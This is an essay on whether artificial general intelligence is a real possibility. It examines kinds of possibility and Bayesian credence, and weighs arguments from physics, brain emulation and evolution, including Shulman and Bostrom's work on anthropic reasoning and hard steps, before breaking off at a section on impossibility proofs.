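# Whether a General AI That Has Not Been Built Is a Real Possibility

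## What does it mean to say that an unbuilt machine is possible?

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an artificial system that does most intellectual work at least as well as humans across a wide range of fields. Researchers have hoped to build one since the 1950s, but for most of that time nobody could name a method that would produce it. People have disagreed for just as long about whether it is possible. Some say general AI is a fantasy because nobody knows how to make it. Others say it must be possible because brains are physical objects that do intellectual work.

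Two people who seem to disagree about whether general AI is possible may be using the word in different senses. One might mean that no engineer alive could write down a working design, and the other that no law of nature rules the machine out. Both claims were true of flying machines in 1800, when nobody could build an aeroplane but birds flew, so physics clearly allowed flight. Before weighing an argument about general AI, it helps to know which sense of "possible" it uses and exactly what the machine is supposed to do.

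### What counts as general AI

The definition above is close to one from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The definition above replaces "economically valuable" with "intellectual", which excludes plumbing, because it takes a body, and includes mathematics that hardly anyone pays for. Both definitions are based on performance, so a system that did the work would count whether or not it was conscious, had goals of its own or worked anything like a brain. "Most" is vague, and Sarma and colleagues concede that the wording leaves open which tasks qualify.

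They also distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. Only the first matters for whether people can build a general AI, so one machine that ran once in a laboratory would be enough to show that they can.

A small change in definition can greatly change the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047. For "full automation of labour", the median was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Quoting only the later date would therefore suggest deep doubt about the machines, when much of the doubt may be about whether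 employers would adopt them.

Whether general AI is still unbuilt also depends on how it is defined. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally agreed. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no test is generally accepted. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that same month that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. He quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks the early large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were already general because the range of things one could ask of them was open-ended, even though they did not perform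 very well. A pocket calculator is the reverse, superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, does not call current systems AGI because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole internet to learn.

If Agüera y Arcas's definition is right, general AI already exists, so nobody needs to argue that it is possible. Bach's definition makes the machine harder to build than the one used here, under which it doesn't matter how much a system had to read. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about whether AGI is achieved, near or possible to people using different definitions without saying so, but it does not choose among them. Clearer definitions will not settle every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still come to very different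 conclusions.

### Logical, physical and technical possibility

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature also allow it, and technically possible, or buildable, if people could make it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists "cannot" sentences that fit these levels well. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because that is a contradiction whatever the laws of physics are. Nothing can travel faster than light, because the laws of this universe rule it out, although one can coherently describe a universe with other laws where something does. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. The laws of physics allow the trip, and a spacecraft in low orbit covers the distance in about a quarter of an hour, so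 this technical "cannot" applies only to present-day airliners.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gives an example closer to AI: a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a given length, and the machine finds one that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. Block uses it as a counterexample to the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies. The machine would have that capacity but, he argues, no intelligence. He considers the objection that the list would be far too long. There are roughly 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's talk takes 100 sentences. The list then has (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe.

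Block's answer is that his argument needs only logical possibility. If the view he attacks is a claim about the very concept of intelligence, then a single coherent counterexample refutes it, buildable or not. (He goes on to suggest that the machine might be physically possible after all. If matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, a small volume could hold any amount of information, and a restricted vocabulary such as the 850 words of Basic English would shorten the list.)

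The same machine moves down the levels as the conversation gets shorter. For three sentences, the list has 10⁴⁵ entries. Storing it at one atom per bit would take between one and two per cent of the atoms in the Earth. No law of nature forbids this, but no human project could do it. A machine that only has to answer a single opening line needs 10¹⁵ entries, which a large data centre could hold, but somebody would still have to write more than 120,000 replies for every person on Earth.

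In *If and Then*, a critique of the ethical debate about nanotechnology, Nordmann (2007) complains that talk about future technologies tends to confuse physical possibility with technical possibility. He calls something physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature outright, and technically possible if humans can build it. He takes the point from Alasdair Urquhart, who had made it about thought experiments in the philosophy of mind. A program that passes for human in conversation, such as Block's list, exists in the purely mathematical sense, but it does not follow that anyone could build a device to run it.

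Logical possibility is the easiest kind to establish for general AI. Even Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who finds true AI utterly implausible, grants it. People who cite brains as evidence are arguing that general AI is physically possible. Most people want to know whether engineers could build it, which the existence of brains does not show on its own.

### Why "unbuildable" needs a limit

The physicist David Deutsch uses a different criterion. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. He then argues that someone could eventually do whatever the laws allow. If no law forbids a task but an obstacle stands in the way, either more knowledge or wealth would remove the obstacle, or it must remain whatever anyone learns. Deutsch calls obstacles of the first kind parochial, and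 they do not count against possibility. Obstacles of the second kind cannot exist, because the statement that one must remain would itself express a law of nature against the task, and by assumption there is no such law.

The argument looks sound as long as nobody sets a deadline. It could be true of some task that no one will work out how to do it before 2100. That would not be a law of nature, but it would matter about as much as one to people making plans in 2026. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch includes time and resources in the description of the task. He considers transformations "to be performed in a given time with given resources" and says each is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable "given the right knowledge". That last condition is the problem for general AI, because the person who calls it a fantasy was complaining that we lack the knowledge.

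No run of failures could confirm that a general AI is unbuildable if the claim sets no limit on time or resources, because a believer can always ask for another century. Only a law of nature or a proof could confirm it, and either would establish the stronger claim that the machine is physically or logically impossible. With a limit, the claim is distinct from impossibility and can be refuted. For example, a working machine in 2060 would refute the claim that people cannot build a general AI by 2100 with the computers that the world could power. If 2100 arrived without a general AI, that would show only that nobody had built one. Whether it was also good evidence that nobody could have would depend on how hard people had tried.

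"Buildable" therefore means that people could construct the thing with the time, knowledge and resources they might realistically have. That surely includes several decades of well-funded research and surely excludes ten thousand years or the mass of a planet, but the cases in between are debatable. The knowledge has to include what research could plausibly discover as well as what is already known, because otherwise every invention would have been unbuildable until it was invented.

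### Possible for all anyone knows

All of these kinds of possibility concern the world itself. Williamson's *Modal Science* calls physical and practical possibility objective and contrasts them with epistemic possibility. Something is epistemically possible if what we know does not rule it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example that it might rain tomorrow, given what we know about the weather. Epistemic possibility varies from person to person. A detective who has checked Fred's alibi can rule him out as the killer, even if a colleague who has not seen the file is unable to do so.

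Something can be epistemically possible without being objectively possible. In 1700 a careful person had no good way to rule out a perpetual motion machine, so for that person it was epistemically possible, although it was never physically possible. Similarly, "general AI is possible, for all anyone knows" means only that nobody has shown general AI to be impossible, which is compatible with its being unbuildable. The less one knows, the easier this is to say, so it is a poor reason for expecting anything. People who go from "nobody has proved it impossible" to "it is possible" have usually switched from the epistemic sense of "possible" to the objective one.

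### Real possibility

This question needs a sense of "possible" that is stronger than "not ruled out" but weaker than "likely". Climate scientists need one too, because some of the worst outcomes they consider come from models they don't trust enough to use for predictions.

Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, draws on a dispute about Antarctica. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard used a model of the ice sheet to argue that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100, partly because tall ice cliffs might collapse one after another once the floating ice in front of them had gone. Earlier estimates, which left out the collapsing cliffs, had stopped at 0.45 metres, but nobody had ruled out a metre. Clerc and colleagues objected that if the floating ice takes days or weeks to disappear, a cliff has to be about 540 metres tall to collapse, not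 the 90 metres or so that earlier work had assumed. Both sides assumed that to call an outcome possible, one has to show how it could come about. If "possible" meant only "not ruled out", DeConto and Pollard would not have needed a model, and their critics would have had nothing to criticise.

Katzav's definition of a real possibility follows this practice. A state of affairs is a real possibility if nobody knows that it does not obtain and it is compatible with "the basic way things are" in its domain. Compatible here means that circumstances something like the actual ones would bring it about through something like the actual laws or mechanisms. In a footnote he offers this definition only as a sufficient condition, so something that failed it might still be a real possibility on other grounds. His matching account of epistemic possibility is stricter than the usual one. It requires a claim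 to be consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how its domain basically works. Katzav (2025) defends it again in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*.

The scientists he studies seem to need more than a little evidence before they call something possible. In 1980 Imbrie and Imbrie published a two-equation model of the ice ages in which the world goes on cooling for another 23,000 years. They concluded only that the model implied this, not that the actual climate might do it.

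The precautionary principle is roughly the rule that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. Philosophers who defend it count an outcome as a real possibility if the evidence for it meets a minimum, called the de minimis threshold, even if nobody can give the outcome a precise probability. An understood mechanism, independent lines of evidence, agreement among experts, and precedents all help an outcome meet this threshold.

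On Katzav's definition, an unbuilt general AI is a real possibility only if nobody knows that it will never exist, so a proof that it is impossible would rule it out. Something like present circumstances, with their computers, researchers and budgets, would also have to lead to the machine through something like the mechanisms already at work, such as programs that learn from data. The words "something like" are loose enough that this route need not be a blueprint, but expecting that somebody will have an idea does not identify a mechanism. The existence of brains shows that one natural process led to general intelligence. Whether engineering is enough like that process is a separate question.

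The evidence threshold is a different kind of test. If machines took over one kind of intellectual work after another, that record could be enough for general AI to meet the threshold, even if nobody understood why the methods worked. Conversely, Katzav's conditions could hold because a route to general AI existed, even if hardly anyone had evidence of it. Apart from the clause about what is known, his real possibilities are facts about the world. In practice, anyone who claims that general AI is a real possibility has to give positive support of one kind or the other, not just point to the absence of a refutation.

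### Credence and evidence

Support comes in degrees, and the usual measure for degrees of belief is credence, a probability between 0 and 1. Whether general AI is buildable is an objective question with a yes-or-no answer, and a credence of 0.8 that it is buildable describes how strongly someone believes the answer is yes.

Whether general AI can be built is also a different question from whether it will be. Someone who is 80% confident that it can be built, and who gives it a 50% chance of existing by 2100 if it can, should be 40% confident that it will exist by then (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). Two people can agree about whether general AI is possible and still give very different probabilities that it will exist by a given date.

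Some philosophers doubt that we should assign probabilities to possibilities like this at all. Katzav, for example, typically prefers not to assign them to the output of complex climate models. He suggests that if subjective probabilities are to guide action, they should correspond to something in the world, such as how often a type of event happens in the long run. We have no long run of general AI projects from which to estimate such a frequency.

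If one does use credences, there is a standard rule for changing them. The credence a person holds before taking some piece of evidence into account is the prior. The likelihood ratio of the evidence is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Bayes's rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a credence of 1/4 becomes odds of 1 to 3:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

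Suppose you wonder whether your neighbours have gone away for the weekend, and your prior is 1/4. At nine in the evening their windows are dark. You think that this would have a probability of 0.9 if they were away and 0.3 if they were at home, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds go from 1 to 3 up to 3 to 3, and your credence is now 1/2. Then you notice their car in the drive. If the probability of that is 0.2 when they are away and 0.8 when they are at home, the likelihood ratio is 1/4, the odds fall to 1 to 4, and your credence drops to 1/5. (Multiplying twice like this assumes that, once it is settled whether the neighbours are away, the car tells you nothing more about the windows.)

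Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable whether or not general AI is buildable has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it changes nothing, however striking it is. An observation that fits the view that general AI is unbuildable supports that view only if it is less probable on the rival view. The rule also implies that no evidence can change the mind of someone who is completely certain. If someone's prior probability that general AI is buildable is exactly 0, their odds are 0 to 1, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so they would have to keep denying that it is buildable even after it had been built.

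## Does the human brain show that a general AI can be built?

Human brains do intellectual work across a wide range of fields, and as far as anyone can tell they are made of ordinary matter. Two arguments for general AI start from these observations. The argument from physics is that a computer can in principle simulate any physical object, so it can simulate a brain. The argument from evolution is that if blind mutation and selection produced general intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. People often offer both as reasons to expect that somebody will build a general AI. That is a claim about technical possibility, and the arguments need to be examined to see whether they support it.

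### The argument from physics

Deutsch gave a short version in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He thought that AI researchers had failed completely. Their field, he wrote, had made "no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". He concluded all the same that AGI must be possible, because the laws of physics make computation universal. Given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer could reproduce whatever those laws require an object to do, in as much detail as one likes. (His AGI is more demanding than the one defined here. It would have every cognitive ability characteristic of people, above all the ability to create new explanations.)

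Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as one likes.
3. So some program would make a computer behave like a brain.
4. A computer that behaved like a brain would do the intellectual work that brains do.
5. So nothing in principle stands in the way of general AI.

Step 2 is easy to confuse with the more famous Church-Turing thesis. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that if a person can work out a function by following a fixed procedure, a Turing machine can compute it. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. The thesis leaves open whether brains follow such procedures. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding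 directly from it that the mind is a computer, a mistake that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini calls the Church-Turing fallacy. The argument needs a stronger and more controversial claim about physics.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed what is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite system that could really exist. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the simulation from the system, even statistically. A Turing machine cannot meet this standard in classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and a classical system therefore has more possible states than there are finite inputs to represent them. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and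 argued that, given what we know about the forces of nature, it could simulate every real finite system. The difference between the two machines matters less for brains, because the argument about general AI needs only a close approximation. A quantum computer is also faster at some tasks, but it computes no function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot.

Deutsch regards the principle as an empirical claim with the same standing as the conservation of energy. A well-tested theory that contradicted it would refute it, though no single experiment could. Hypercomputation, in which a physical device computes what no Turing machine can, is logically possible. According to *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), anyone who denies that a computer could simulate the universe has to show that hypercomputation happens in nature, and nobody has any evidence that it does.

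The mathematician Roger Penrose thinks that brains depend on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers (2010) gives a good reply in *The Singularity*, which is that engineers could then build a machine that exploits the same processes, since a general AI does not have to be a conventional computer. Penrose's view, if correct, would refute step 2 but leave general AI physically possible, because no known law distinguishes matter that grew into a certain arrangement from matter that somebody arranged that way. Someone who denies even physical possibility would have to hold that something nonphysical helps to run the brain and that nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this stronger view but does not consider the matter entirely settled. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, as this report's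 definition of general AI does, and so sets aside the separate worry that a simulated brain would understand nothing.

### Does anyone need to copy a brain exactly?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) attack the argument without appealing to anything nonphysical. (They also argue separately that general AI is mathematically impossible.) They point out that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture and not a theorem, and that physics has good models mostly of artificial or highly idealised systems. Deutsch would agree that the principle is a conjecture. A conjecture that fits every well-tested theory is still reasonable to believe, so this objection lowers one's confidence only a little.

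Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about data is more damaging. To simulate a system, one needs the equations that govern it and its state at the start. For a brain, this means the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a description or any way of measuring one. Even one byte per particle, far less than needed, would fill about 600 twenty-terabyte hard drives for every person alive. Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulation may be physically possible in principle, but they reject it as technically impossible because they think nobody could ever obtain the model.

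They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one of the courses a brain's life might take, so it would not predict what happens in an open environment. This matters for predicting what a particular person will do next year. But a general AI only has to do the mathematics as well as a human mathematician, who also lives only one life and cannot forecast the world.

The natural answer to the problem of the 10²⁶ particles is that the copy need not be exact. More than eight billion living people do intellectual work, and no two of their brains have the same arrangement of particles. Each brain's arrangement also changes from one second to the next while its abilities stay much the same. Intelligence therefore cannot depend on the exact quantum state. Accordingly, Chalmers asks only for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

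*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) names the amount of detail a faithful brain model needs as a central unresolved question. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or the model might also need particular proteins, the glial cells that surround neurons, and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions. The price of mapping connections has dropped from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae, and researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies. At $100 per neuron, mapping the human brain's neurons (a little under 10¹¹) would cost up to $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

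A wiring diagram is also not enough, because researchers cannot yet work out from the wiring how the neurons behave. They need recordings for that, and no method has captured every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Computing power seems to be less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, although with much simplified neurons. The answer to Landgrebe and Smith therefore replaces an impossible measurement with an open research problem. Nobody has shown that the problem is insoluble, and the physics of computation does not show how long a solution would take.

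Engineers could also ignore the brain and look for some other program that does the same work. The argument from physics helps even less here, because it implies that a suitable program exists, in the sense that Block's list of all sensible conversations exists, but gives no way to find it. Deutsch himself thinks we lack a philosophical understanding of how people create explanations, and he suspects that a single idea might be all that is missing. Humans have this ability and apes do not, so he reasons that the instructions for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This seems too quick. A short change can transform a program that already does most of the job, but the length of that change is a poor guide to how much work faces someone who has to write the whole program.

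### The argument from evolution

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the fact that brains evolved. His general rule was that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. He compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. He thought AI mainly lacked speed. In his view, the computers of the day were up to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing, and engineers could close the gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, says there was no guarantee that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power.

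Chalmers reduces the evolutionary argument to three lines:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents us from using our abilities.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and the last clause covers disasters and decisions not to go ahead. The reasoning behind the second premise is that people have foresight and evolution doesn't, so people should be able to reach the same result faster. Chalmers notes that one could object that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise more plausible, but anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now deny the first.

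In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine whether we can rule out such luck. They first separate two arguments that Chalmers's three lines combine. One is that engineers might match evolution by solving the same problem in their own way, and the other is that they might do it by rerunning evolution on a computer.

The version about solving the problem, called the argument from problem difficulty, has four premises. Evolution produced human intelligence. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution. If it is non-hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers. And if it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. How plausible the third premise is depends on one's confidence in engineers, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Someone confident enough that researchers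 will find clever tricks would expect them to solve even problems that defeated evolution, and so would not need the argument. The argument matters most to people who think that human search is better than blind search, but only to a limited extent.

### Rerunning evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on a claim about hardware rather than on confidence in engineers. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, tests them, and makes altered copies of the best. If computers could repeat as much selection as our ancestors went through, they should produce intelligence comparable to ours, unless evolution was very lucky.

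Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to simulate the evolution of brains. They count only the past billion years, because nervous systems are younger than that and engineers do not have to reinvent cells. The largest share of the computing would go to running the brains of all the creatures being tested. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, a generous figure, makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten to include other animals makes 10²⁵. To simulate these neurons for a billion years within one year, a computer has to run them a billion times faster than real time, which takes as much computing as running 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.

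The total depends on how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and a more realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models take up to 10,000 times as many as the electrical model, while coarse models that lump neurons together could take as little as a thousandth of what the simple one does. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top follows from their inputs, but their lowest figure for a neuron would give 10³⁴ at the bottom, so the bottom of their range looks too low by a factor of 1,000.

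The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second. They assumed that computers became ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would be 10¹⁵ times faster after a century, which would barely reach the lowest estimate of 10³¹. Supercomputers have since improved at close to the assumed rate. El Capitan, the American machine that topped the rankings in November 2025, ran at about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. AI data centres use less precise arithmetic and run faster. A million chips doing 10¹⁵ operations per second each would reach 10²¹, which is still ten billion times too slow for the lowest estimate.

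A programmer could use far less computation than evolution did. Evolution does not select specifically for intelligence. Much of its selection is for traits such as immunity to parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A programmer could leave all this out and test abstract reasoning directly. On the other hand, the estimate doesn't include the computation needed to simulate bodies or a world for them to live in. Shulman and Bostrom say that the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". A reduction of 25 might make the project feasible already, while 5 would leave it hopeless. They conclude that the argument from evolutionary algorithms probably fails, which leaves the argument from problem difficulty.

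### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Both versions assume that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible universes. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, many simple designs for intelligence exist, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

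Intelligence evolved on the one planet we know to have life, but this does not show that Hard Intelligence is false. Whether or not Hard Intelligence is true, every evolved civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because planets where it failed to evolve have nobody to record the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them.

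In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, but we could easily have found ourselves on a planet without it. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to see any, so its existence is evidence that it is not that hard to evolve. Intelligence is different because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligent life.

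One might then say that our existence has probability 1 on both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and our existence would not be evidence for either hypothesis. This reasoning is disputed, and Shulman and Bostrom set out the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules. You look at your door and find a number no higher than 10. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

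According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, here the people God actually created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000. If you then learn that you are in one of those ten rooms, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favor of heads, so your credence in heads should be 100/101.

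Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, you should think tails is a hundred times as likely. Seeing the number then favours heads by a factor of 100, which cancels the first effect and leaves your credence in heads at 1/2.

Shulman illustrates the appeal of the self-indication assumption (SIA) with an imagined radio show that tosses a coin and calls one random phone number if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. Nobody objects to this, because you would have been around to notice if the phone had stayed silent. SIA applies the same reasoning to coming into existence. People who reject SIA think the comparison fails, since nobody was waiting to find out whether they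 would exist.

The choice between SSA and SIA greatly affects what we should infer from our existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, with "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class, our existence favours neither Hard Intelligence nor Non-hard Intelligence, because everyone in the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, someone who began with equal credence in the two should now consider Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a follower of SIA should still be almost certain that Hard Intelligence is false.

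That looks more like a reason to distrust SIA than a strength of it. SIA settles a question in biology with almost no evidence from biology. It also implies that anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom mention both problems and do not choose between the assumptions. Anyone unsure about SIA should at least want to know what the fossil record supports without it.

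### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

The selection effect guarantees that we find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not that we find anything similar in other branches of the tree of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and they can use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus, after several failed attempts, pulls the cork from a sealed fishbowl to eat the lobster inside. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. One called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

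Such cases of convergent evolution count against the idea that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's took extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the earlier and later steps. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and perhaps some obscure feature of their common ancestor that later made large brains possible. If that inheritance was a fluke, they all benefited from it, so their convergence doesn't show that it was likely. An octopus might also think in a way that could never be extended to human level, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess and be useless for anything else. No other living species has reached human level, though this may be because the first species to do so occupied the niche or wiped out its rivals, as humans have caused many extinctions.

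The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Human-level intelligence appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the period in which the Earth can support life, with a little over a billion years left. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from this timing in 1983 that our evolution was improbable. Nothing connects the time that intelligence typically takes to evolve with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if they were about equal. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should probably have appeared much earlier. The remaining possibility is that it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, in which case it would evolve on only a few planets and would tend to appear late on those.

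In the "hard steps" model, evolution has to pass several steps, each of which would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson explains how such steps behave with an example about locks. People have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but in one success the three longest times might be about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The hardest locks all seem equally hard because anyone who spent ten hours on one missed the deadline. Even a lock that took a million years on average would look the same. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that the same mathematics has been used since 1953 to describe how cancers arise through a series of mutations, and that cancer data have confirmed its predictions about timing.

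The model limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard any one of them was. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it evolves within the first four-fifths of the habitable period is therefore 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21%, so our timing would be unremarkable. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 it is about 1 in 5 billion. This rules out a history in which luck sped up evolution at a very large number of steps. But a single step with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the dates, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that, without SIA, the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

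The model also suggests when the lucky steps occurred, which matters more for AI. At most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. If there were seven in all and the last completed human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six also fell within that period is less than 1%. Hard steps in the distant past may not matter to engineers. Even if the origin of life or of multicellular animals was extremely improbable, a programmer doesn't have to repeat it. An improbable step in the design of early neurons would be more worrying, because a programmer might need to find the same solution.

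Carter's reasoning depends on there being no other explanation for our late arrival. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. For most of its history, the Earth's surface may have been unfit for humans and for some of the organisms that had to come before them, so each development had to wait for the environment to change. Intelligence could then have been likely to evolve, but unable to do so sooner. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and the record fits it fairly well, since the five most popular candidate steps, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are on average 0.84 billion years apart. But if two quite different models explain the same dates, the dates are not strong evidence that our evolution was improbable.

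### Which kind of possibility the arguments reach

The argument from physics makes a very strong case that general AI is physically possible. Brains exist, and nothing suggests that the laws of nature forbid people from making something that does the same work. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle implies that a computer could do it. This should raise one's credence that general AI is buildable, but only by ruling out that it is physically impossible. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.2 to general AI being physically impossible, 0.3 to its being physically possible but beyond human engineers, and 0.5 to its being buildable. If the argument persuades her to drop the first possibility, her credence that it is buildable rises to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The odds that it is buildable rather than beyond human engineers stay at 5 to 3.

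The argument from evolution bears on the odds that engineers can build a general AI, because it concerns how hard the problem is. If intelligence was not hard for a blind process to produce, that is some reason to think engineers can produce it too. Octopuses and crows provide moderate evidence that it was not hard once nervous systems had appeared, and people who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) will think the support overwhelming. Even then, we would need evidence about engineers to conclude that they can do what evolution did.

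Hard Intelligence would not show that general AI is unbuildable, because engineers can study the brains that evolution produced instead of having to repeat its luck. This would be true even if the odds of intelligence evolving were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The technical question is then how well people can read and copy those brains. Brain emulation currently lacks the necessary recordings, and it is not yet known which details of the brain matter. Artificial evolution would need at least ten billion times more computing power than is now available, unless shortcuts can make up the difference.

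## Has anyone proved that a general AI cannot be built?

Several philosophers and scientists claim to have proved that general AI is impossible. If one of the proofs worked, we would not need to ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve or how much of the brain engineers would have to copy. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics cannot describe the kind of system that produces intelligence. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that no computer could learn human behaviour from examples in a reasonable time. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose made an older argument, which starts from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof.

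### Can mathematics describe a mind?

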